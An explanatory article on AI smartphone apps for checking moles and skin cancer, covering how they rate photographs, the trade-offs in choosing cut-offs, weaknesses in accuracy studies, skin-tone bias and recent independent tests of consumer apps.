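# AI Tools for Checking Your Own Skin: What They Promise and How Safe They Are

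## What are AI skin-check tools, and what do they promise?

AI skin-check tools are phone apps and online assistants for people who have noticed something on their skin, typically a mole that has grown or darkened, and must decide whether to see a doctor. The user photographs the spot, and the software returns an answer such as a risk rating or a list of conditions that look similar. Most makers say the answer is not a diagnosis, but claim it helps users decide whether to book an appointment and how soon. A wrong decision can give a melanoma time to grow, or use up an appointment on a harmless mole and possibly leave an unnecessary scar.

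### Moles, cancers and the route to a diagnosis

Doctors call any distinct mark, spot or growth on the skin a lesion, whether or not it is harmless. A mole (naevus) is a benign growth of pigment cells. Melanoma is a cancer of the same cells, so an early melanoma can look very similar to a mole.

The more common skin cancers, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, grow from keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the skin's outer layer. Doctors group the two as keratinocyte cancers. They are usually less deadly than melanoma, which is much rarer but causes most deaths from skin cancer. De Carvalho, Noels and colleagues (2019) report in *Development of smartphone apps for skin cancer risk assessment* that more than 3 million people in the United States were treated for keratinocyte cancer in 2012. They cite 2018 estimates of about 91,000 new melanomas and 9,300 melanoma deaths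 in the country.

The best-known premalignant skin lesion is actinic keratosis, a rough patch on sun-damaged skin that can turn into squamous cell carcinoma but often does not. SkinVision, the Amsterdam company behind one of the most widely used apps, says its software can recognise actinic keratosis as well as melanoma and the two keratinocyte cancers. A high-risk rating from such an app may therefore point to a lesion that is not cancer and may never become cancer.

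Melanoma is the main reason speed matters. Surgeons can often cure an early one by cutting it out, as Willem, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) note in *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, but the risk that it returns rises substantially as the tumour thickens, and again if it ulcerates or reaches the lymph nodes. At the earliest stages, doctors generally do not scan the rest of the body because hidden spread is so unlikely. The harm from a delay of some months depends on how fast the melanoma is growing, which nobody can tell from a single look.

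A diagnosis normally takes several steps. A doctor first looks at the lesion with the naked eye and asks about its history. A doctor trained in dermoscopy may then view the lesion through a lit magnifier that shows structures below the surface. If the doctor still suspects cancer, they remove all or part of the lesion for a biopsy, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. This examination, called histology, is the usual standard for deciding whether a lesion was cancer, and researchers use it to judge whether an app was right. A photograph from an ordinary phone can substitute only for the naked-eye look.

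A doctor's first look is not very reliable either. In Britain and the Netherlands, a general practitioner (GP) sees the patient first and decides whether to refer them to a dermatologist. According to de Carvalho and colleagues, one British and one Dutch study put the sensitivity of GPs without special training below 60%, meaning that they recognised fewer than six in ten skin cancers. In Dutch research, 69% of GP consultations about suspicious lesions ended in a benign diagnosis, as did about 40% of referrals to dermatologists for suspected cancer. The paper makes the case for SkinVision's app, and one of its five authors is a researcher at the company, so one would expect it to emphasise GPs' failings. Still, an app need not match a dermatologist to be useful, as long as it improves on what people and their GPs do without it.

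### The ABCDE signs

Doctors had an aid for this decision before there were apps. The ABCDE checklist gives the public five warning signs of melanoma:

- **Asymmetry:** one half of the spot does not match the other.
- **Border:** the edge is uneven or blurred.
- **Colour:** the spot has several colours or an irregular one.
- **Diameter:** it is more than 6 mm across, about the width of a pencil eraser.
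- **Evolving:** it is changing.

SkinVision tells users to make an appointment if they notice any of the first four signs, and always to consult a doctor about a spot that changes in shape or colour, itches or bleeds. Taken literally, this advice means that someone with a changing mole should see a doctor without checking the app first. The app can help only when the signs are unclear or users don't trust their own judgment.

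That covers many cases, because the checklist has gaps. Plenty of harmless moles are lopsided or wider than 6 mm. Every melanoma starts small, and the fast-growing nodular type can be round and evenly coloured. Keratinocyte cancers often look like a pearly bump or a scaly patch, which a list written for pigmented spots describes badly. Evolution may be the most telling sign, but noticing it requires remembering how the spot looked before. The makers of the University of Edinburgh's *TrackYourSpot*, an app for photographing lesions, say most people cannot recall a spot's appearance from a few months ago. The Skin Cancer Foundation, an American charity, estimates that roughly 80% of melanomas appear as new marks and only 20% arise from existing moles, a figure that Med-Tech News cites in *App develops new feature for use in skin self examination*. By that estimate, someone who checks only their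 existing moles would miss most melanomas.

### Five kinds of answer

The tools differ most usefully in what the user gets back, since that determines how much the user still has to work out alone.

A **risk rating** requires the least interpretation from the user. In SkinVision's app, the user marks the spot on a body map, photographs it with the app's camera and selects "Smart Check". The software rates the risk as low or high and advises the user on what to do next. In some cases, dermatologists also review the photograph. The app is sold in Europe but has not yet been cleared in the United States. In March, SkinVision (2026) announced a trial with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, to meet the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, according to the announcement.

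In June 2026 the British firm Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, which goes further than giving a rating. It uses an ordinary smartphone photograph to make what the firm calls an autonomous clinical decision, either discharging the patient or routing them to a specialist. People cannot download it themselves. They get it through a healthcare provider, such as a GP practice or a pharmacy, which is there to take over when the software flags something.

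Other tools return a **list of possible conditions**. Aysa, from the American company VisualDx, asks for a photograph and a few answers, then offers possible matches and next steps, such as self-care or a visit to a clinician. It covers about 200 skin conditions, most of them unrelated to cancer, and was still on Apple's App Store in May 2026. Google announced a more ambitious tool in 2021, later known as DermAssist, which drew on 288 conditions and carried a European safety mark but never went on sale in the United States. Google's *Transforming healthcare with AI* now describes it as "no longer in development". In some countries, Google Lens, the company's image search, finds pictures on the web that resemble the user's skin, which Google says is not a medical analysis. Users of any such list still have to decide what to do, which is a separate skill from naming the condition. In *Research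 into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, Google researchers Sayres and Liu (2026) report that a list of this kind made people much better at naming a condition but did not significantly improve their choice of what to do.

A tool that offers **comparison with an earlier photograph** can leave the judgement entirely to the user. Miiskin stores close-up pictures of moles and shows them side by side, with a coin in the frame for scale. On some phones, it can also photograph the whole body to help the user spot new marks. Cancer Care Map's *Miiskin app*, an independent listing, states that the app is for self-checking and monitoring and does not diagnose cancer. The app was still in Apple's App Store in June 2026, and by then Miiskin was also selling online consultations with dermatologists.

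Those consultations are an example of **a remote specialist's opinion**, which SkinVision also still sells, as a service called Standard Check. The company's specialists review the photograph and send a recommendation within about 48 hours. SkinVision suggests the service for spots that do not contrast strongly with the surrounding skin, or when the lighting is too poor for the software, and charges for it separately from its subscriptions. Here the phone is mostly used to send a picture to a teledermatologist, a skin specialist who assesses photographs remotely.

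The last kind is **a chatbot's answer**. General assistants such as ChatGPT, which need no separate download, accept a photograph and reply in conversation. They aren't designed specifically to judge moles, and the same picture might bring a list of conditions, a reassurance or advice to see a doctor, depending partly on how the user asks. About one-third of adults already turn to AI for health information, though that figure covers all health questions, not only skin photographs.

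Real products mix these kinds. SkinMy, an iPhone app, combines an instant risk assessment and a "confidence percentage" with monthly tracking and paid reviews by dermatologists. Users of such an app may not always know whether a person or a program judged their picture.

### What the makers promise

The boldest promise is earlier detection. SkinVision's *Skin Cancer Melanoma Tracking App* describes the service as "designed to provide accurate and timely skin cancer detection", but adds that the result "is not a diagnosis". Neil Daly, who founded and runs Skin Analytics, goes much further in the launch announcement for DERM Zero: "We see a world where no one dies of skin cancer". Makers tend to support the promise with a count of cancers found. For instance, DigitalHealth.London's *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer* credits the app with helping to find more than 35,000.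 Such a count cannot show that the cancers were found earlier, because people who photograph a spot are already worried about it, and some would have seen a doctor that same week anyway. Better evidence would be a comparison showing that people with the tool had thinner melanomas removed and, in the long run, fewer deaths than similar people without it. A rise in the number of cancers found would not be enough, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

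Makers also promise fewer needless visits. SkinVision (2026) reported in June that 80% of its Dutch primary-care users in the first quarter of the year had received a low-risk rating and "were reassured at home". Among those with a high-risk rating, 24% reported a confirmed skin cancer. The company describes these results as early and self-reported by users. A larger problem is that the 80% figure doesn't measure avoided visits, because some of those users would never have gone to a doctor and others may have gone anyway. An unknown number may also have been falsely reassured because the software missed a cancer. To confirm that the app reduces needless visits, a study would have to count every appointment and biopsy among people offered the app and people not offered it, including visits prompted by high-risk ratings. It would also have to follow people with low ratings long enough to find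 missed cancers.

AI skin-check tools promise access where specialists are scarce, and the shortage is real. When VisualDx (2018) launched Aysa, it cited an average wait of 32 days for a routine skin examination in American cities. Google cited ["a global shortage of specialists"] when it announced its own tool, and Peggy Bui, a product manager at the company, told Lovett, in *Google gives a sneak peek into its new AI dermatology assistant*, that waits can run from months to a year. Lack of a nearby specialist may well lead to more deaths. De Carvalho and colleagues cite an American study that linked having a dermatologist in the county to 35% lower melanoma mortality, although such counties probably differ in other ways as well. But an app widens access only to a first opinion. It cannot perform a biopsy, so someone with a high-risk rating in a place without dermatologists still needs somebody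 to remove the lesion and somebody to examine it.

Evidence for this promise would have to show that people who lack access to specialists use the tools and reach treatment sooner as a result. According to SkinVision's user figures from 2018, about two-thirds of the people who had used it for an assessment lived in the Netherlands, Australia, the United Kingdom, New Zealand or Belgium, all wealthy countries. Of those who gave their age, 31% were under 30 and only 7% were 60 or older, though skin cancer is mainly a disease of later life. The figures are old, and many users gave no age, but they suggest that the people who download such an app are not necessarily the ones who most need it.

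### The three measures behind the claims

Makers rarely publish the kinds of evidence just described, but they do publish two measures of accuracy. **Sensitivity** is the share of cancers that the tool flags, and **specificity** is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. SkinVision advertises over 90% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Neither figure means much alone. A tool that flagged every photograph would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, because it would send everyone to the doctor.

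Sensitivity and specificity are often checked against different kinds of evidence. Histology can confirm that a flagged lesion was cancer, but doctors do not usually cut out a spot that looks harmless. In the 2018 test of SkinVision's software that de Carvalho and colleagues describe, histology had confirmed the 285 cancers, while dermatologists affiliated with the company had judged the other 6,000 lesions benign from photographs. The test's specificity therefore measures how often the software agreed with those dermatologists that a lesion was benign.

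The third measure, **prevalence**, is the share of all checked lesions that are cancer, which depends on the people being checked and not on the tool. It is high in a hospital clinic, where a GP has already sent home many of the patients with harmless moles, and much lower among people photographing spots they notice at home. Even if an app has the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, a far larger proportion of its alarms will be false at home than in the clinic.

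## How does a phone turn a photograph into a risk rating, and where does it go wrong?

A dedicated app can rate a photograph of a mole within moments. The software checks the picture, calculates a score and compares it with a cut-off chosen by the maker. In some services a dermatologist then looks at the photograph too. Errors can occur at any of these steps, or earlier, when the user chooses which spot to photograph.

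In 2019 the Dutch insurer CZ offered SkinVision's app free to 2.2 million adults. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, studied 18,960 clients who had at least one successful assessment. They mainly wanted to know how the app affected insurance claims, but they also published the ratings from all 64,128 assessments, which makes the app a good case to follow.

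### Taking the picture

The app rates one lesion at a time, and the user chooses which one. The Dutch users made an average of 3.4 assessments each, some of which may have been repeat pictures of the same spot.

Before rating a picture, the app checks that it is sharp and that the lesion is centred and stands out from the surrounding skin. In the Dutch study, 3,055 assessments (4.8%) failed. The true failure rate may well be higher, because the study left out anyone who never got a picture through. Only 20,777 of the 47,879 people who installed the app had a successful assessment, and nobody knows how many of the others took a picture that failed.

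Some pictures are unusable even with better equipment. HealthDay's *AI-based medical device has high accuracy for skin cancer* (2026) describes a test of DERM+, a tool for clinics, on pictures taken with an iPhone and a dermoscopic lens. Of 1,074 images, 82 failed the suitability check. Rejecting a blurred picture is safer than rating it, and does little harm if the user takes a better one or sees a doctor. But leaving rejected pictures out of accuracy calculations can make the software look better than it is, because the published figure then covers only the pictures it could rate. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of six apps and found high rates of images that the software could not evaluate.

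### From pixels to a score

A picture that passes goes to a convolutional neural network (CNN), the type of image classifier most dedicated apps use. The software usually shrinks the picture to a fixed size first. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021) used 299 by 299 pixels for two of the programs it tested. At that size, a mole that fills a quarter of the picture's width is only about 75 pixels across, so a photo taken from too far away loses a lot of detail.

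The CNN then slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. One filter may give a large total where dark meets light and a total near zero on evenly coloured skin. Later layers apply more filters to those totals, which lets them detect larger patterns, such as a ragged border or a mixture of colours. The last layer combines the results into a single number, *z*, and commonly converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a *z* of 2 gives 0.88.

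The software learns its filters during training. It scores thousands of labelled pictures and adjusts the filters' numbers slightly each time to bring its scores closer to the labels. SkinVision's developers used 131,873 pictures from 31,449 users, each rated for risk by experienced dermatologists, according to HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app*. The pictures were the right kind for training because ordinary users had taken them, but the labels were opinions about photographs. If dermatologists tend to underrate a certain kind of melanoma in photographs, a CNN trained on their ratings will probably do the same.

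The score often isn't a true probability, even though it looks like one. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that the three top programs from a 2020 melanoma-recognition contest often overstated the risk on new data. A score of 0.8 from such a program does not mean that eight in ten similar lesions are melanomas. The same caution applies to any "confidence percentage" in an app, unless the maker has checked it against outcomes among people like the app's users.

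### Choosing the cut-off

To turn the score into advice, the maker has to decide how high it must be before the app displays "high risk". Suppose 1,000 people each photograph one spot, and 20 of the spots are cancers. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
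| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 294 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 catches five more cancers but adds 78 false alarms, or about 16 for each extra cancer. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only two more, with 98 extra false alarms for each. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than a needless appointment, and the maker decides that for every user. The two-way rating also doesn't show how close a score was to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, moles that score 0.49 and 0.02 are both rated low risk.

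Some tools catch most melanomas but also flag many harmless lesions. DERM+ flagged 93.7% of melanomas but cleared only 24.4% of the harmless lesions. Doctors had thought all of those lesions worth a biopsy, so they were harder to judge than most. Consumer apps show the same trade-off. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, reports on a test of ten apps in which the two that caught every melanoma had a specificity of 15% or less.

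Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the program must separate cancers from harmless lesions better. Researchers measure this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Even a program with a good AUC can fail if its cut-off does not suit new pictures. Daneshjou and colleagues trained one program on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscopy images. It flagged 68% of the cancers in its own test images, but only 4% of those in ordinary clinical photographs with the same cut-off. Its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.65, so it could still tell cancers from other spots a little, but nearly all of the cancers now scored below the cut-off. Going from dermoscopy to plain photographs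 is a large change, and a maker that trains on phone pictures should see a smaller drop. It would still need to check the cut-off on its own users' pictures.

### What the Dutch dermatologists changed

In the Netherlands, the app showed the CNN's low-risk or high-risk rating straight away. Trained teledermatologists then looked at every photograph and wrote to the user within 48 hours if they thought the rating needed changing. The rating didn't show how soon to act, but the teledermatologists could tell the user to see a doctor urgently or within four weeks, to keep an eye on the spot without worrying, or to take another picture.

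The CNN rated 45,990 pictures (71.7% of all assessments) as low risk and 15,083 (23.5%) as high risk. The low-risk total includes 8,490 rated "low risk with symptoms", presumably because the user had reported something such as itching or bleeding. The dermatologists raised 1,277 of the low ratings (2.8%) and lowered 5,098 of the high ones (33.8%). That left 11,262 pictures rated high risk, a quarter fewer than the CNN had flagged.

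Without review, the CNN raised many more alarms than dermatologists thought necessary. It also missed some high-risk pictures. The 2.8% is a share of many more pictures than the 33.8%, and of the pictures that ended up as high risk, the CNN had rated 11% as low. The people who took them first read a reassuring result, and the correction could arrive up to two days later. They would have had no correction without a review, and SkinVision's dermatologists currently review only some of the photographs.

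None of this shows whether the CNN or the dermatologists were right. If the dermatologists were always right, the CNN's sensitivity in this study would be 89% and its specificity 90%, but like the specificity in SkinVision's 2018 test, these figures only measure agreement with dermatologists. A dermatologist who lowered a rating may have spared someone a pointless appointment or dismissed a melanoma. Agreement is also weak evidence that a rating was correct, because the program was trained on dermatologists' opinions and both sides judged the same photograph. The reviewers may also have leaned towards the CNN's answer if they could see it.

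Only histology, or long enough follow-up of the lesions that nobody removed, could show whether a particular rating was correct. Smak Gregoor and colleagues had neither, and their insurance data did not include the type or stage of any cancer.

### Poor pictures and unfamiliar lesions

Two slightly different photographs of the same mole give a CNN different sets of numbers, even though a person would recognise the mole at once. Blur softens the edges that the CNN's filters respond to, and a warm bulb shifts the colours. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) warned some participants in their experiment that a small rotation, a little blur or a change in brightness can greatly alter a program's prediction, even though the lesion is the same. Developers often train a CNN on rotated and flipped copies of each picture to make its predictions more consistent,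 but this does not fully solve the problem. If two photographs of a mole get different ratings, the user has no good reason to believe the more reassuring one.

Some lesions are hard to judge from any picture. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of CNN on a public set of dermoscopy images and collected 190 images that the programs consistently got wrong. They mixed these with 80 that every program got right and showed them to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis was 0.61 on the images the programs got right and 0.08 on the ones they got wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

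Cino and colleagues call image quality a primary driver of these shared failures. That seems too strong, because the dermatologists had trouble with blur or poor quality in 18 of the 270 images. Most of the hard images probably showed lesions that resemble something else. If so, a teledermatologist who reviews an app's photographs will correct some of the app's mistakes but repeat others, and a sharper camera would help only a little.

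A program can also fail when the lesion is unlike anything in its training images. A CNN trained only on moles and tumours will still return a score for eczema or an infected bite. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They trained a program on 35,346 images of growths, then ran it on a collection made up mostly of conditions absent from its training images, such as rashes and infections. Its balanced accuracy, meaning its average success rate across the categories, fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Guessing among the seven new categories would have given about 0.14.

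Part of the drop in performance may come from the change of camera, because the program was trained on dermoscopy images and the new images were ordinary photographs. A lack of the right labels doesn't fully explain the failure, since Kunwor and colleagues had fitted a new final step to the new categories.

Software can warn of this to some extent. The system that Ventura and colleagues used gives each picture a "reliability score", based on how similarly the program processes that picture and its training images. In one of their examples, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. An app could treat such a case like a blurred photograph and withhold the rating.

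Melanomas without pigment combine several of these problems. They can look like a pink bump, a scar or an insect bite. They are uncommon, so training sets probably contain few of them. They may also contrast too little with the surrounding skin for the app to pick them out, and in such cases SkinVision recommends its human review service instead. A user looking for dark moles may not think to photograph a pink one.

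### What the camera never receives

An app can rate only the lesions that people photograph, which may not include the most dangerous one. People cannot easily photograph their own scalp or back, though a partner can help with the back. Many never look between their toes. Hair hides some lesions, and a melanoma under a nail may show only as a dark streak.

Accuracy tests seldom count lesions that users fail to photograph. In the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, clinicians chose the lesions and took the pictures, so the results don't measure how well users do either. An app could therefore find a much smaller share of cancers in everyday use than in tests. If it flags 90% of the cancers it is shown, but users photograph only 70% of the cancers on their skin, it finds 63% of them. Improving the CNN cannot raise that share above 70%.

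A photograph also leaves out what a doctor learns by touching and asking. A doctor can feel whether a lump is firm, and can often feel the roughness of an actinic keratosis more easily than see it. A patient can mention that a mole has grown since the spring, that a parent had melanoma or that they take drugs that suppress the immune system. Some apps ask a few questions, but a CNN that receives only pixels cannot use the answers.

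*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* (2026) suggests that a patient's history can matter a great deal. Dermflow, which asked questions as well as examining the picture, included the right condition in its list of possibilities for 86.2% of 87 images. A general AI model given the same images without any history did so for 24.1%. The comparison favors Dermflow, because the researchers had written a typical history for each condition and the two programs differed in other ways. The images included no melanomas, so the result applies more to rashes and miscellaneous growths than to suspicious moles, though knowing that a mole had changed would probably help in assessing it too.

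### Skin tone

Researchers usually record skin tone on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale. *CAMEO* (2026) describes it as running from type I, the palest skin, which always burns in the sun and never tans, to type VI, brown or black skin that does not burn. However, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) points out that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin colour, and other researchers have questioned whether it gives consistent results.

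Even by this rough measure, dark skin is scarce in the pictures that developers use. The exact share is often unknown because few pictures are labelled by skin type. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (2024) cites an assessment of image collections in which only 2.1% of the pictures had such a label. Test sets have the same weakness. When Dominique and colleagues wanted to check the leading melanoma programs by skin type, one of their two test sets had no usable skin-type records, and the other had so few people of types IV to VI that they analysed only types I and II. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that dermoscopy studies in general rarely give sensitivity and specificity separately by skin type.

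The shortage matters because a CNN trained mostly on pale skin has learned what a brown lesion looks like against a pale background. On dark skin the contrast is weaker and the colours differ; redness, for instance, often appears purple, brown or grey. The program can go wrong as early as finding the lesion's edge. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which programs that outline lesions did worse on darker skin.

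Daneshjou and colleagues built the Diverse Dermatology Images set to measure the effect on diagnosis. They searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for Black patients who had had a biopsy, then matched each lesion, where possible, with one of the same diagnosis on light skin, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. Every lesion therefore had a histology result. The first version held 440 photographs, including 49 cancers on skin of types I and II and 48 on types V and VI. Three existing programs all did worse than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light. For two of them, the share of cancers flagged also differed sharply:

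| Program | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers flagged, light skin | Cancers flagged, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |

The third was the HAM 10000 program, whose cut-off failed for everyone. Its AUC was 0.72 on light skin and 0.57 on dark.

The set was also difficult for reasons other than skin tone. It contains many rare conditions, and every lesion in it had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy. When Daneshjou and colleagues kept only the common conditions, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same on light and dark skin. It still flagged a smaller share of the cancers on dark skin, but that difference could be due to chance. DeepDerm still flagged 71% of cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin. ModelDerm's developers had trained it on pictures of both white and Asian patients, while the other two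 programs were trained mostly on pictures of white patients. Daneshjou and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to even out performance between groups, but none closed the gap. They concluded that the lack of varied pictures was the main obstacle.

Newer programs do better overall, but they are still less accurate on darker skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled results published since 2020 and found an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. This means the programs would rate a random harmless lesion as riskier than a random cancer about 11% of the time on lighter skin and 18% of the time on darker skin. The gap is similar in size to the one between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone settings (0.81). The clinic and smartphone figures come from different studies, so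 differences in patients and lesions may explain some of the gap between them.

Kunwor and colleagues question whether skin tone is the main problem. They tested four programs on the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which by then had 656 pictures, and found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group varied by program, and for the cancer-trained program it was the lightest skin. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance alone will produce some gap. The researchers argue that unfamiliar conditions hurt performance more than skin tone does, because performance fell much further on rashes and infections. But they measured that fall on a different task, naming a category of disease instead of separating cancers from harmless lesions, so it is hard to compare with the skin-tone gaps.

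A person with dark skin and a worrying mole more urgently needs to know what share of cancers on skin like theirs a current app would flag, and neither AUC nor balanced accuracy measures that. Researchers are slowly starting to test the products themselves. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026), for example, tested ChatGPT and three phone apps on 102 images from the Stanford set. Naming the condition accurately may not be enough either. Dermflow named conditions about equally well across skin tones, but dermatologists scored its management plans at 4.20 out of 5 for the lightest group and 3.47 for the darkest, even though it had the correct diagnosis in every case. Rashes accounted for most of that drop, and scores for growths did not decline significantly.

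Developers are trying several ways to make these programs work fairly across skin tones. *LesionTABE* (2026) reports fairer and more accurate results from a method that reduces a program's reliance on skin tone. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that programs trained for a particular range of skin tones generally beat a single program trained on a balanced mixture. That fits an older finding that a program trained mainly on East Asian skin did poorly on white Americans. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the training pictures resemble the user. Separate programs would still need enough pictures of dark skin, which remain scarce. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports that most dermatology apps on sale in Europe lack inclusive training.

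Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, but a far larger share of their cases arises on the soles, on the palms or under the nails, where sunlight plays little part. Training pictures therefore need to show these places on dark skin, as well as arms and backs. People seldom check them, and a nail looks nothing like the skin in most training pictures. Harmless dark streaks under the nails are also common in people with dark skin, so a program that flagged every streak would raise many false alarms. Doctors already tend to diagnose skin cancer later in patients with dark skin, as Daneshjou and colleagues note, and a mistaken low-risk rating could add to the delay. A new dark patch on the sole or a widening streak under a nail is a reason to see a doctor, whatever the app's rating.

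## How accurate are skin-cancer apps when they are tested?

Consumer apps performed poorly in the newest test. Murad Alam of Northwestern University and his colleagues tested ten apps available in April 2026 on photographs from 193 patients, two for each patient. Of the lesions, 110 were harmless and 83 were cancers or premalignant lesions, including 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the results on 1 December.

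According to Gomenyuk, sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%. The weakest app flagged 35 of the 83 cancers and premalignant lesions, and the strongest flagged 80. Specificity ranged from 0% to 80%, and the app with 0% specificity cleared none of the harmless lesions yet still missed at least three of the 83. Two apps reached 90% sensitivity and one reached 80% specificity, but none did both.

The apps differed most on melanoma. Two flagged all 20 melanomas, but neither cleared more than 16 of the 110 harmless lesions. Another missed all 20, which Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who had no part in the study, called "incredibly scary" in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). The sample was small, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. At the usual 95% confidence level, true sensitivity could be as low as 83% for an app that catches all 20 melanomas, and is unlikely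 to be above 17% for one that catches none.

An average over the ten apps would therefore be of little use to most people, because they rely on one app. Popularity may not help them much in choosing it. A "Rash Detector" from a company called I Lov Guitars was among the apps Shah and Agarwal selected when they searched the app stores for the most popular skin apps to test.

### The early studies

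Earlier tests had produced similarly uneven results, usually with fewer lesions. In a 2020 review for the *BMJ*, Freeman and colleagues looked for studies in which people used an app on their own phones to check spots that worried them, with histology or follow-up to determine each diagnosis. None of the nine studies they found closely matched this design. Clinicians chose the lesions in five studies and patients in two, and the other two did not report who chose. In seven studies, researchers or clinicians took the photographs, sometimes with up to ten attempts per lesion. The remaining two used pictures from dermatology archives, from which blurred images had already been removed.

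The studies were also small, with between 15 and 199 lesions each. One test of three unnamed apps left out lesions that were hard to diagnose, which are the ones a worried person most needs help with. Different apps sometimes gave conflicting advice about the same lesion.

SkinVision's app had the best results in the review, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. The review's abstract gives these figures alongside a total of 267 lesions from three studies, but the 80% comes from only one of them, a 2017 paper on patients seen at a hospital in Eindhoven between 2014 and 2016. The app flagged 28 of the 35 cancers and premalignant lesions in that study. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 92%. A published correction had raised the lesion total by identifying SkinScan, an app tested in a 15-lesion study, as SkinVision's predecessor. SkinScan rated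 none of the five melanomas in that study as high risk.

The Eindhoven study also shows how much one app's accuracy can change. SkinVision's original version had flagged 73% of the melanomas in a 2015 study in Munich, where all the lesions were pigmented, the kind it was built to judge. In Eindhoven, where most of the cancers were keratinocyte cancers or their precursors, it flagged 26%. After the developers recalibrated it, sensitivity on the same lesions rose to 71%, but specificity fell from 75% to 56%. They then added patients' answers to questions about the lesion, such as its texture and symptoms, which raised sensitivity to 80% and specificity to 78%.

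### Where the 95% comes from

SkinVision's best-known claim rests on a later test. Udrea, Mitra and colleagues report in *Accuracy of a smartphone application for triage of skin lesions* that a new version of the software flagged 271 of 285 cancers and premalignant lesions (95.1%), including 128 of the 138 melanomas (92.8%). Its specificity was 78.3%, measured on 6,000 lesions that dermatologists had judged benign from photographs. SkinVision still cites the 95% and 78% figures on its website, and says that its latest research with Erasmus MC, a Rotterdam hospital, found accuracy "above the current Standard of Care".

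How the cancers got into the test matters a great deal. The Munich and Eindhoven studies, where experts photographed patients at a clinic, supplied 195 of the 285. The other 90, all melanomas, came from SkinVision's own users. Dermatologists affiliated with the company first reviewed 437,531 assessments made over two years. The company then sent 48,547 messages to users whose spots the dermatologists considered high risk, and to some others where the dermatologists disagreed with the app, asking what their doctors had found. Only 338 users shared a histology result, and 178 of those results were melanomas. The developers used 88 of the melanomas for training and 90 for the test.

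If both the app and the dermatologist had judged a melanoma harmless, nobody wrote to the user, so that melanoma was very unlikely to be included in the test. Freeman and colleagues point out that the app had given all 90 users a high or moderate risk rating at the time. The test therefore measured whether the new version could recognise melanomas that an older version had already rated as at least moderate risk. The new version rated seven of them as low risk.

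Udrea and colleagues also excluded pictures from the user database if they showed skin types V or VI, spots under the nails or close to a visible scar, or skin with an ulcer or a tattoo. Some of these exclusions match the app's intended use. But melanomas can ulcerate or grow under a nail, and the 95% figure is little evidence of how well the app detects those.

The test still has value because it included far more melanomas than any other study of the app, all confirmed by histology. It shows that the software could recognise most melanomas that had already attracted attention, but it is poor evidence about those that had not, for which a self-check would be most valuable.

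The claim that the app beats the standard of care is harder to support. Udrea and colleagues compared their result with dermatologists' sensitivity in other studies, which used different lesions. To show that the app is better than a GP, a study would have to test both on the same patients.

### Tests in the clinic

In 2022, Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, ran a small test and warned the public against relying on phone apps. The hospital's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* argues that earlier research, in which computers outperformed dermatologists, had not adequately reproduced real clinical conditions. The test is weak evidence, and Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist at the hospital, called it "just an initial, small, study" in Practical Dermatology's *Apps to detect skin cancer not ready for prime time*. She said that a larger sample across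 skin tones and diseases might give different results.

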